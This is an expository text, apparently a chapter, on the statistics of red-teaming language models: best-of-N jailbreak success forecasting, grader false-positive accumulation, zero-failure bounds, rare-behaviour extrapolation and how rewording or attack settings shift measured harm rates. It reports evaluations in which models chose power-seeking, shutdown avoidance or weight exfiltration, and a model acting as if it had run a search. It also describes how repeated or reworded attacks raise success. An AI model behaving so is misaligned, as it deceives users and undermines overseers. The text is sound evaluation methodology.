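An attacker with a script can make thousands of attempts, which is more than most testers can run on every item. The formula for k up to K only covers as many attempts as the tester has already run. An item with no failures in 100 attempts may have a failure probability of zero or of 0.5%. At 0.5%, it would pass all 100 attempts 61% of the time but would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000. To forecast the any-of-1,000 rate, a tester has to assume something about how many items of each kind there are.

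The most common assumption is that the $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* builds a forecasting method on it, called SABER. The tester runs the same number of attempts on each item, counts the failures, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Working from counts instead of observed percentages matters when there are few attempts, because 0 failures out of 5 is weak evidence that $p_i$ is zero. For large N, the share of items with at least one failure is then approximately

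$$\text{any-of-}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of items that have not yet failed shrinks as a power of N. The smaller α is, the more items lie close to zero and the more slowly the any-of-N rate rises.

In its preferred version, SABER takes the rate that the tester observed at n attempts and uses only α to carry it forward:

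$$\text{any-of-}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{any-of-}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The uneven model in the first table has an any-of-100 rate of 52% and α = 0.3. At 1,000 attempts, the formula predicts 1 − 0.48 × 0.1^0.3, or 76%, and the exact figure is 75%. This model follows a beta distribution, so the close match only shows that the approximation works when its main assumption is true. The concentrated model's curve stops rising at 10%, so any positive α would wrongly predict further growth.

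SABER used real jailbreak results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000. The paper's abstract reports a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points (the introduction reports 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The fitted α and β apply to one combination of requests, attack, model and grader, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) challenges the beta assumption, at least for attacks that retry randomly perturbed copies of a request, and proposes that $p_i$ follows a log-normal distribution instead. A log-normal distribution has fewer items that almost never fail than a beta distribution does, and these items determine what happens at large N.

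Under the beta model, every tenfold increase in attempts eventually multiplies the share of surviving items by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$. Under Biroli's model, that share shrinks by a larger factor as the number of attempts grows. He tested this with 400 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He fitted the models on results from up to 100 perturbed copies of each request, then ran a separate test with 10,000 copies, each answered once. For the 7B model under one grader, the exponent corresponding to α rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000, and his fitted model predicted 0.13 and 0.63. A tester who assumed the exponent would stay at 0.13 would therefore have underestimated how many requests eventually fail.

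Biroli reports errors as ratios of predicted to observed survivors, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over budgets between 100 and 10,000 attempts. In ordinary ratios, his forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 across the two models and three ways of grading. The beta forecasts were off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94, and a plain power law by 1.4 to about 20. His model also did better than the beta model when he fitted both on half the requests and predicted the other half. In one of those six tests, though, both were off by factors of about 2.9 and 3.9, because one or two requests determined the result.

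To make these forecasts, Biroli collected 300 answers to each of the 100 perturbed copies, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times the number in the run he was predicting. The results support the log-normal shape for two small models, but they don't show how well it would forecast from only 100 answers per request, as most testers want to do.

Biroli's second finding applies to any study that makes many attempts on few requests. With a finite list, the easier requests fail one by one until the hardest one dominates the survival curve, which then falls exponentially. For the 3B model under its more lenient grader, this happened after about 110 attempts, even with 400 requests. Other researchers had reported a switch to exponential growth as if it were a property of the models. Biroli attributes it to the size of the dataset, and the switch came earlier when he recalculated the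 curve with fewer requests. After the switch, further attempts give precise information about the hardest request but very little about the population of requests.

Both forecasting methods, like the any-of-k formula, leave out attacks that use each answer to improve the next attempt. Forecasts for a whole deployment also need an estimate of what users will ask, which neither method provides.

### Comparing attacks with different budgets

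Any-of-k success rates rise faster for some attacks than for others, so the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. In the SABER paper's example with GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench, one attack had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher rate by 15 attempts. A claim that one attack is stronger than another is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts, even if both rates are exact.

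Nguyen and colleagues produced a larger reversal by changing the rules for comparing two attacks, DeepInception and one called rewriting, on 50 requests to the open model Vicuna-7B. Under the original rules, DeepInception got one answer per request, while rewriting ran five searches and generated up to 25 answers. In the follow-up, each attack got at most five answers per request, and rewriting ran only one search. A Qwen3 model graded the results.

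| Share of 50 requests with a success | DeepInception | Rewriting | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets (1 answer; up to 25 answers) | 32% | 64% | Rewriting, by 32 points |
| Revised budgets (up to 5 answers each) | 66% | 16% | DeepInception, by 50 points |

Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once and don't claim that these differences are statistically significant. If we treat the two attacks' results as independent, though, the standard error of each gap is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal. It is harder to tell which change caused it, because the revised rules removed four of rewriting's five searches as well as most of its answers, and each search starts from a different point. The rules also don't equalise the amount of computation, since rewriting makes extra calls to the model to revise and check its prompts.

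DeepInception's own increase is easier to interpret because only the number of attempts changed. If every request had the same 32% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would have succeeded on about 85% of requests. The observed figure was 66%, as one would expect if some requests were much easier than others.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unmodified request as many times as the attack is attempted, a baseline that few attack papers report. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 20 attempts, and sending the same requests unmodified succeeds on 45% within 20 attempts, the attack adds 15 percentage points. Comparing the attack with a single unmodified attempt would wrongly include the gains from repetition in the attack's effect.

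### How grader mistakes accumulate

The same team also ran this baseline alone with many more attempts, sending each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times with no jailbreak and at the default temperature of a popular program for running models locally. When they had sent each request once, all three graders had given the model a failure rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one failure was 100% according to the rule that looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to a classifier trained for grading, and 50% according to the Qwen3 grader.

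Nguyen and colleagues also looked through the answers themselves and put the figure at about 42%, which they call an informal judgement. Some answers the automated graders accepted were incoherent text containing words from the request. So part of the increase is real, because a model that refused every request when asked once probably did give harmful answers to many of them when asked 100 times. Another part comes from grading errors, which could occur on any of the 100 answers to each request.

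To see how large the second part can get, let f be the grader's false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a harmless answer. If its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of k harmless answers with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

This is the any-of-k formula with grader errors in place of model failures. At f = 1.4%, a grader would wrongly flag about 13% of harmless items within 10 attempts and 76% within 100. If the made-up model had this grader, and the grader caught every real failure, the model's measured per-attempt rate would be 4.4% instead of 3%, and its measured any-of-100 rate would be 78% instead of 10%. Adding items wouldn't reduce these errors.

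The 1.4% comes from a real grader, the open model Granite Guardian. In Biroli's 10,000-attempt run on the 3B model, it flagged about 1.4% of answers to the 20 requests it flagged least often. Biroli read 500 of the run's answers without seeing the graders' verdicts. His sample included 97 of those flagged answers on which a second grader had disagreed, and he judged only 2 of the 97 harmful.

Across all 400 requests, he judged 14% of Granite's flags correct, compared with 79% for the second grader, a classifier released with HarmBench. Based on the counts in his audit, Granite wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless answers overall, so 1.4% is on the low side for this grader. The rate also varies between requests. Grader mistakes that cluster on certain requests accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts, for the same reason that concentrated failures do.

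Graders also miss real failures. Of 96 answers that neither grader had flagged, Biroli judged 3 harmful. The two graders passed 3.8 million answers, so if that rate held throughout, they would have missed around 119,000 harmful answers and caught around 29,000. Missed failures distort an any-of-k score less than false alarms do, because a request that fails repeatedly gives the grader more chances to flag it. False alarms accumulate with more attempts, so a grader with any false-positive rate above zero will eventually flag every item.

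One response is to count an attack as successful only if every verdict agrees. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested this rule with four jailbreak attacks, five models and two versions of Llama Guard, a grading model. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 configurations but did not change the ranking of the attacks. The paper used only 10 prompts with five random seeds, so a single changed verdict could move one run's score by 10 points.

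Monteuuis and colleagues describe the success rate from one verdict as inflated. Even with a perfect grader, however, an all-of-10 rate would be lower than a single-verdict rate if the attack didn't work every time. In this experiment, the fall came entirely from the grader. When the researchers set its temperature to 0, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, the rate at ten verdicts equalled the rate at one. With the temperature at 1, one attack's success rate fell from 86% to 32% at ten verdicts. The metric measured how consistently the grader judged an answer, and it gives little information about whether a jailbreak would work again on a fresh attempt.

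All-of-k counting removes false alarms, since a grader that errs independently on 1.4% of harmless answers will almost never do so ten times in a row. But it greatly increases the effect of missed failures. If a grader catches 80% of harmful answers, an item that fails on all ten attempts has only an 11% chance of being counted as a failure (0.8¹⁰), so the score would be too low instead of too high.

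It is usually better to keep the any-of-k count and have a person check the flagged answers. Nguyen and colleagues advise validating a grader on the whole procedure, including the selection of one answer from many, because accuracy on ordinary single answers doesn't carry over to selected ones. Checking a 50-item test is not much work, since the person only needs to read each item's flagged answers until they find a real failure. If they find none, the item shouldn't count as a failure.

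## Failures too rare to appear in a test

Repeated attempts expose failures that a single attempt misses, but only on the items in the test. Suppose a tester tries each of 200 items once on a new model, and the grader flags none of the answers. The score is 0%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0% too.

### What a zero rules out

Let p be the true per-attempt rate. If the 200 trials are independent, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^{200}$. A model with a 3% rate would get through the test without a failure only 0.2% of the time, so the tester can reasonably rule out a rate that high. A model with a 0.5% rate would do so 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a test with no failures has a 5% chance, and solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

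$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 200 trials, the bound is 1.49%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By this rule, 0 failures in 200 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%, or about 15,000 failures in a million uses like those tested.

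The exact interval described earlier gives an upper limit of 1.8%, because only half of its 5% error applies to the upper end. Testers who want 99% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which gives about 4.6/n, or 2.3% here.

| Trials, none of which fails | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 3,000 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
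| 2,995,731 | 1 in a million | 1 |

Bounding a model's failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if there are no failures, and about 47,000 if there is one. To pass the shorter test reliably, the model has to be much safer than the bound. A model that fails once in 100,000 trials on average still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 trials.

The n in this bound is the number of items, not the number of answers. If 1% of requests always produce a failure, a random set of 200 requests has a 13% chance of containing none of them. In that case, a tester who ran each request ten times and used n = 2,000 in the rule of three would get a bound of 0.15%, well below the true rate of 1%.

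A test can also show no failures because the grader missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects in a trial to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If a grader catches only 80% of real failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate rises from 1.5% to 1.9%.

Resampling the results of a test can't produce a failure that the test didn't record, because it only reuses the verdicts the tester already has. If all 200 verdicts are "no failure", redrawing 200 of them at random gives a failure rate of 0% every time, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. Any subset of the items also gives 0%, so a graph of the score against the number of items is flat from the first item. A model that never fails would produce the same graph as one with a 0.5% failure rate that happened not to fail during the test.

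### Forecasting from near misses

Few testers can write and grade three million independent items. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead try to get more information from each item. They measure each item's $p_i$, which they call its elicitation probability, because it can show that one item came much closer to failure than another. Many items with no observed failures do have a small probability of failing, as the test with 100 answers per request from Llama 2 showed.

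The forecast by Jones and colleagues has five steps:

1. Estimate $p_i$ for every test item.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$ and puts very small probabilities on a workable scale.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. In a test of n items, about one request in n should exceed the highest score, and about ten in n should exceed the tenth highest.
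4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, through those ten points, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$.
5. Extend the line to the score that one request in N exceeds, where N is the number of queries expected in deployment. That score is $-(\ln N + b)/a$, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line in step 4 is straight far enough into the tail. They justify this choice mainly by analogy with how models improve during training, so whether it is a good assumption depends on how well the forecasts work.

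Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10⁵ and the highest is 1 in 10³. The exponent falls from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6, between the 1-in-100 query and the 1-in-1,000 query. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again, giving 1.8 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.08 for the worst of 100,000. Without having seen any harmful answers, the tester could therefore forecast probabilities of 1.6% and 8.3% for those two queries.

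Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest $p_i$ among the N queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose $p_i$ exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer, $1 - \prod(1 - p_i)$. Of the three, aggregate risk is closest to what a tester who has seen no failures wants to know.

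### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse forecasts, a model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers measured $p_i$ on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 questions, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. They forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same questions.

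The researchers also forecast misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being taken offline or move its own weights elsewhere. For the test items, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores $\psi_i$ instead of a line to the top ten. Jones and colleagues call it log-normal because it makes −ln $p_i$ log-normal, whereas Biroli's model makes $p_i$ itself log-normal. Jones and colleagues report average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts to ordinary factors.

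| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten line | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 items | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | factor of 11 | factor of 12,600 |

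The line did better than the baseline in every row, but its errors varied widely in size. Its misuse forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average in the table cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically off by a factor of at least 2,500. The line underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Going from 100 to 1,000 test items reduced the line's typical error nearly fivefold but helped the baseline much less.

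For most of the misuse results, the researchers calculated the probability that the model gives one specific harmful answer. This takes no sampling, but a model can convey the same information in other words. They therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 questions per topic and counting those that contained a key term. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5. With sampling, though, the rule of three applies to each item, so an item with no failures in 100 answers may still have a $p_i$ of 3%. To get ten usable scores, the tester needs ten items that have already failed at least once.

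*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to measure small probabilities. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. An answer the original gives a thousandth as often as the unsafe version does counts as a thousandth of a failure. This matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, but it requires access to the model's weights.

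They then used these estimates to predict the worst case on unseen requests. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easy. They split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, 30% for testing and 70% for "deployment", so for nearly every paraphrase in the deployment set, the test set contained another paraphrase of the same request. The deployment set was also little more than twice as large as the test set.

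### When the forecast fails

The top ten scores contain no information about kinds of request that are missing from the test. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries is missing from 90% of 1,000-item tests, but is almost certain to appear among 90,000 queries. If it is much more dangerous than the rest, the forecast will be far too low. The rule of three therefore still applies to kinds of request that a test may have missed.

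Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

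They split the forecast's error into three parts:

- The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test to the next. With the usual way of placing the points on the line, this tends to make forecasts too high.
- The tail may be curved. Even a normal distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel case, doesn't have an exactly straight tail, and curvature can push the forecast in either direction.
- The test may lack a rare and dangerous kind of request, which makes the forecast too low.

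A fixed safety margin won't correct all of these errors, because their direction can change with the number of test prompts. In simulations with a similar set of WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst case in a set ten times the size of the test. On average, forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were too low, those from 5,000 were slightly too high, and those from 25,000 were clearly too high.

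Their remedy is to fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold, and a gentler version reduced it about threefold on the WildChat prompts. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. Even if the method works on larger models, it produces a different model, so it can't correct a forecast for a model that the developer leaves unchanged.

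Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail and that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance. They suggest checking the fit for each forecast and adding uncertainty estimates. Their experiments covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, because measuring the true values at real scale would cost too much. They argue that forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation. In their misuse results from 1,000 items, the error did not grow between 10,000 and 90,000 queries. This is mildly encouraging, but a forecast from 1,000 items to a billion queries spans six orders of magnitude.

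The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries or a small beta test will be representative enough, and leave robustness to differences between test and deployment queries for later work. But Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can still differ by any amount in their worst case.

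OpenAI has tried building tests from past queries. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and counted the failures. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. The error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, and less from changes in what users asked.

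This approach counts failures without extrapolating, so the zero-failure bound applies in full. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

Users who adapt are a harder problem, because their queries depend on the model's answers. Jones and colleagues assumed in their misuse experiments that attackers don't adapt, but they concede that real attackers may, and that ordinary users may find new uses for a more capable model. They propose monitoring the highest elicitation probability after release and updating the forecast as queries come in. That could help a developer notice a change sooner, but it doesn't help them decide whether to release the model.

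### Sampling the tail on purpose

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates rare failure rates on tasks that models almost always get right. It uses importance sampling, which tests more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate for that bias. For failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, it reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million trials to reach that precision at a rate of 0.01%. Among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, the estimated failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

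In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours in stages, using a method called RareTrap that needs only the model's responses. It draws random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations of them that produce responses at least as severe, and repeats. The final estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If each of three stages keeps a tenth of its prompts, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000. They applied the method to ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

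RareTrap needs a graded measure of severity. The experiments measured overlong and repetitive responses, which are easier to grade than harmful ones. The prompts are also artificial, assembled from random points in another model's vocabulary space. Eshra and colleagues therefore call the probabilities controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

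## Rewording requests and changing their detail

So far each item has been a single fixed text. Rewording an item adds a source of sampling error, while changing how detailed it is usually changes which behaviour the test measures.

### The error that more items cannot remove

Suppose a tester writes m templates and applies all of them to each of n items, with k attempts at each combination. As before, the score's error depends on the variance between items ($V_{\text{item}}$) and between attempts ($V_{\text{attempt}}$). Templates add two more sources: some cause more failures across the whole list ($V_{\text{wording}}$), and some work only on particular items ($V_{\text{interaction}}$). The average score has variance

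$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{wording}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{nm} + \frac{V_{\text{attempt}}}{nmk}$$

This simplifies a formula that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts from the statistics of educational testing. It treats the templates as a random sample of all the reasonable ones. The second term doesn't contain n, so adding items doesn't reduce it. If the template effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, a test with one template has a 5-point error from this term however many items it uses, while ten templates reduce that error to 5/√10, or about 1.6 points.

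The made-up model from earlier fails too rarely for a 5-point shift to make sense, so this example uses one that fails on 20% of attempts. Its variances are 0.08 for items, 0.0025 for wordings, 0.04 for their interaction and 0.0375 for attempts. The table compares four ways to divide 2,000 answers.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 items, one template, ten attempts each | 5.6 points |
| 2,000 items, one template | 5.1 points |
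| 200 items, each in all ten templates | 2.6 points |
| 2,000 items, each in one of ten templates | 1.8 points |

For the second design, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points, and the resulting 95% interval would contain the true rate only about a quarter of the time. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy and notes that a margin of error from one wording is only a lower bound. Adding items makes the mistake worse, because the interval narrows while its center stays just as far from the true rate.

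The last design gives the most precise average because it uses the most items, but only the third shows which items fail under one template and pass under another.

Rewording doesn't always need this much of the budget. On MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best plan was to use every available question before adding wordings. At larger budgets, this plan had roughly half the error of one that used every question in a single wording.

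The best evidence of how much wording affects scores on harmful requests comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). It tested five models on 370 requests, each in five versions: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mix of the two languages, and an indirect question. The standard deviation across versions, calculated from the published rates, ranges from 1.0 points for GPT-4o to 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3, though a little of this variation is sampling noise. A 5-point shift is therefore realistic for some models but near the top of the range.

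Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) report much larger shifts in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. They tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on the 520 requests in AdvBench, switching three parts of the prompt on and off: a system prompt asking for caution, a template for how the answer should begin, and a jailbreak attack. A grading model scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). The researchers compared the scores using Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether one set of values tends to be higher than another.

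Under one attack, removing the caution prompt made a significant difference for four of the six models with data. Llama 2's attack success rate rose from 22% to 31%, and Llama 3's rose from 1.5% to 6.5%. Removing the answer template made a significant difference for all seven models and reduced the rate for one version of Zephyr from 96% to 0%. For one Mistral model, removing the caution prompt had opposite effects on two attacks, raising the success rate of this one from 8% to 17% and lowering that of another from 15% to 8%.

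Shifts this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The study lists the same Llama 2 configuration in three comparisons, at 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2%, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The Mann–Whitney test also treats the two sets of answers as unrelated although they come from the same requests, so it probably misses some real differences. Machado and colleagues call these changes "small prompt modifications", but adding an instruction changes more than the wording. Messing's formula requires wordings that keep the task and the answer format the same. The rates with and without the caution prompt are different target quantities, and their average would describe neither situation.

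### Mean, worst wording and union

Even when every version of a request means the same thing, there are several ways to combine the results. Let $p_{iw}$ be the probability that item i fails under wording w. The mean rate is the average of $p_{iw}$ over items and wordings. The worst-wording rate takes the average over items for each wording separately and reports the highest. The union is the share of items that fail under at least one wording:

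$$\text{union} = \text{mean over items of } 1 - \prod_{w=1}^{m}(1 - p_{iw})$$

The mean is the natural choice for someone who wants to know how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer, provided the wordings resemble theirs. The worst-wording rate suits an attacker who uses one phrasing for everything, and the union suits an attacker who keeps rephrasing. These are the results from Zhou and colleagues, with the means calculated from their rates:

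| Model | Original wording | Mean of five | Worst wording | Union of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 looks most dangerous by the first three measures and Gemini 2.5 Pro by the fourth. For three of the five models, the original wording gave a higher rate than the average wording. The paper's title says that single prompts underestimate the problem, but this is true only in comparison with the union, which can't be lower because it includes the original wording's failures.

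The union also shares a weakness with any-of-k rates, because five wordings give a model five chances to fail. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times at temperature 0 to two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests that had been safe became unsafe, whereas rewording had exposed new failures on 9.2% and 6.2% of requests. Repetition therefore doesn't explain the result for those two models. Zhou and colleagues did not run the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap, and in Larsen's experiments some models did change their verdicts at temperature 0.

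On average, any one of the five wordings accounted for 53% of the union, any two for 73% and any three for 85%. Zhou and colleagues suggest budgeting for about three. That figure applies only to these five wordings, three of which came from the same translation software. A sixth could enlarge the union, so reports of a union score should state the number of wordings, m, just as reports of an any-of-k score should state k.

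Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, apply the same idea to the settings of jailbreak attacks, such as the choice of template. They propose two measures to go with the best success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best rate and the mean rate as a share of the best:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best} - \text{mean}}{\text{best}}$$

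The tests used 100 requests from HarmBench and two attacks, PAIR with nine settings and bijection learning with 36. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. Another measure is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one works.

| Attack and model | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
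| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

VSM depends heavily on which settings the researcher includes, and adding settings that nobody would use can raise it. PAIR's nine settings combine three templates with one, two or three rounds of attack, so the mean includes runs with a smaller budget. Counting only the three-round runs on Mistral-7B raises the mean to 59% and lowers VSM from 0.43 to 0.14. Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from the number of rounds, not the template. For bijection learning on the same model, keeping only the six settings that share the best value of one parameter lowers VSM from 0.80 to 0.19.

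Union Coverage should also be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of runs. On Mistral-7B, three templates with one round each succeeded on 48% of requests, while the best template with three rounds succeeded on 69%, using no more answers. The fair baseline for a union of 36 settings is 36 runs of the best setting, which the study doesn't include.

One objection is that the best rate should be reported because it represents what an attacker can do. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal reply that an attacker can try several settings, and different settings succeed on different requests. This supports reporting the union more than the mean, since no competent attacker picks settings at random. The mean is more useful for comparing papers, because one team may have searched much harder than another for a flattering setting. The best of many noisy rates is also biased upwards. If ten wordings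 all have a true rate of 20%, and the tester tries each on a different 100 items, the highest measured rate will average about 26%.

### How much of the effect comes from grading

Some researchers think models are much less sensitive to wording than the literature suggests. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. With rigid automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Among the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The templates had mostly changed how the answers looked, and the rigid scoring had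 marked correct answers wrong.

This is a serious problem for studies that grade by matching text, including jailbreak studies that search for refusal phrases. It doesn't explain the safety results above, because those studies used language models or trained classifiers as graders. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a person labelled 185 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with it closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was nearly as good for the Chinese answers as for the English ones.

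The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to, because rewording often changes which items fail without changing how many fail. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness varied between templates for 27% of the questions, even though average accuracy barely changed. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmful requests. Only 6 of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original showed a significant change in the average, mostly towards safety, but the union of failures across wordings was well above the failure rate for any single wording. A tester who wants the mean can therefore worry less about wording than one who wants the union.

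Sampling noise can also be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% to 34% of the total variance to differences between answers to the same prompt, and warns that many comparisons based on one answer per prompt may reflect this noise. Answers to creative tasks probably vary more than refusals do, but the remedy for both is to repeat one wording as many times as the test rewords the request.

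### Adding detail to a request

A model can fail on vague and specific requests for different reasons. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model responds, multiplied by the probability that its response is harmful. Suppose a model answers 60% of vague questions about a crime, and 10% of those answers contain something dangerous. It answers 10% of specific questions, and 60% of those answers are dangerous. The failure rate is 6% for both sets of questions, but the developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

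Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved somewhat like this in the study by Zhou and colleagues. When they turned requests into indirect questions, its refusal rate fell from 71% to 62%, but its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.3%. The grading model rated only 82% of the indirect questions as keeping the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings. Part of the drop was therefore due to the questions being less harmful.

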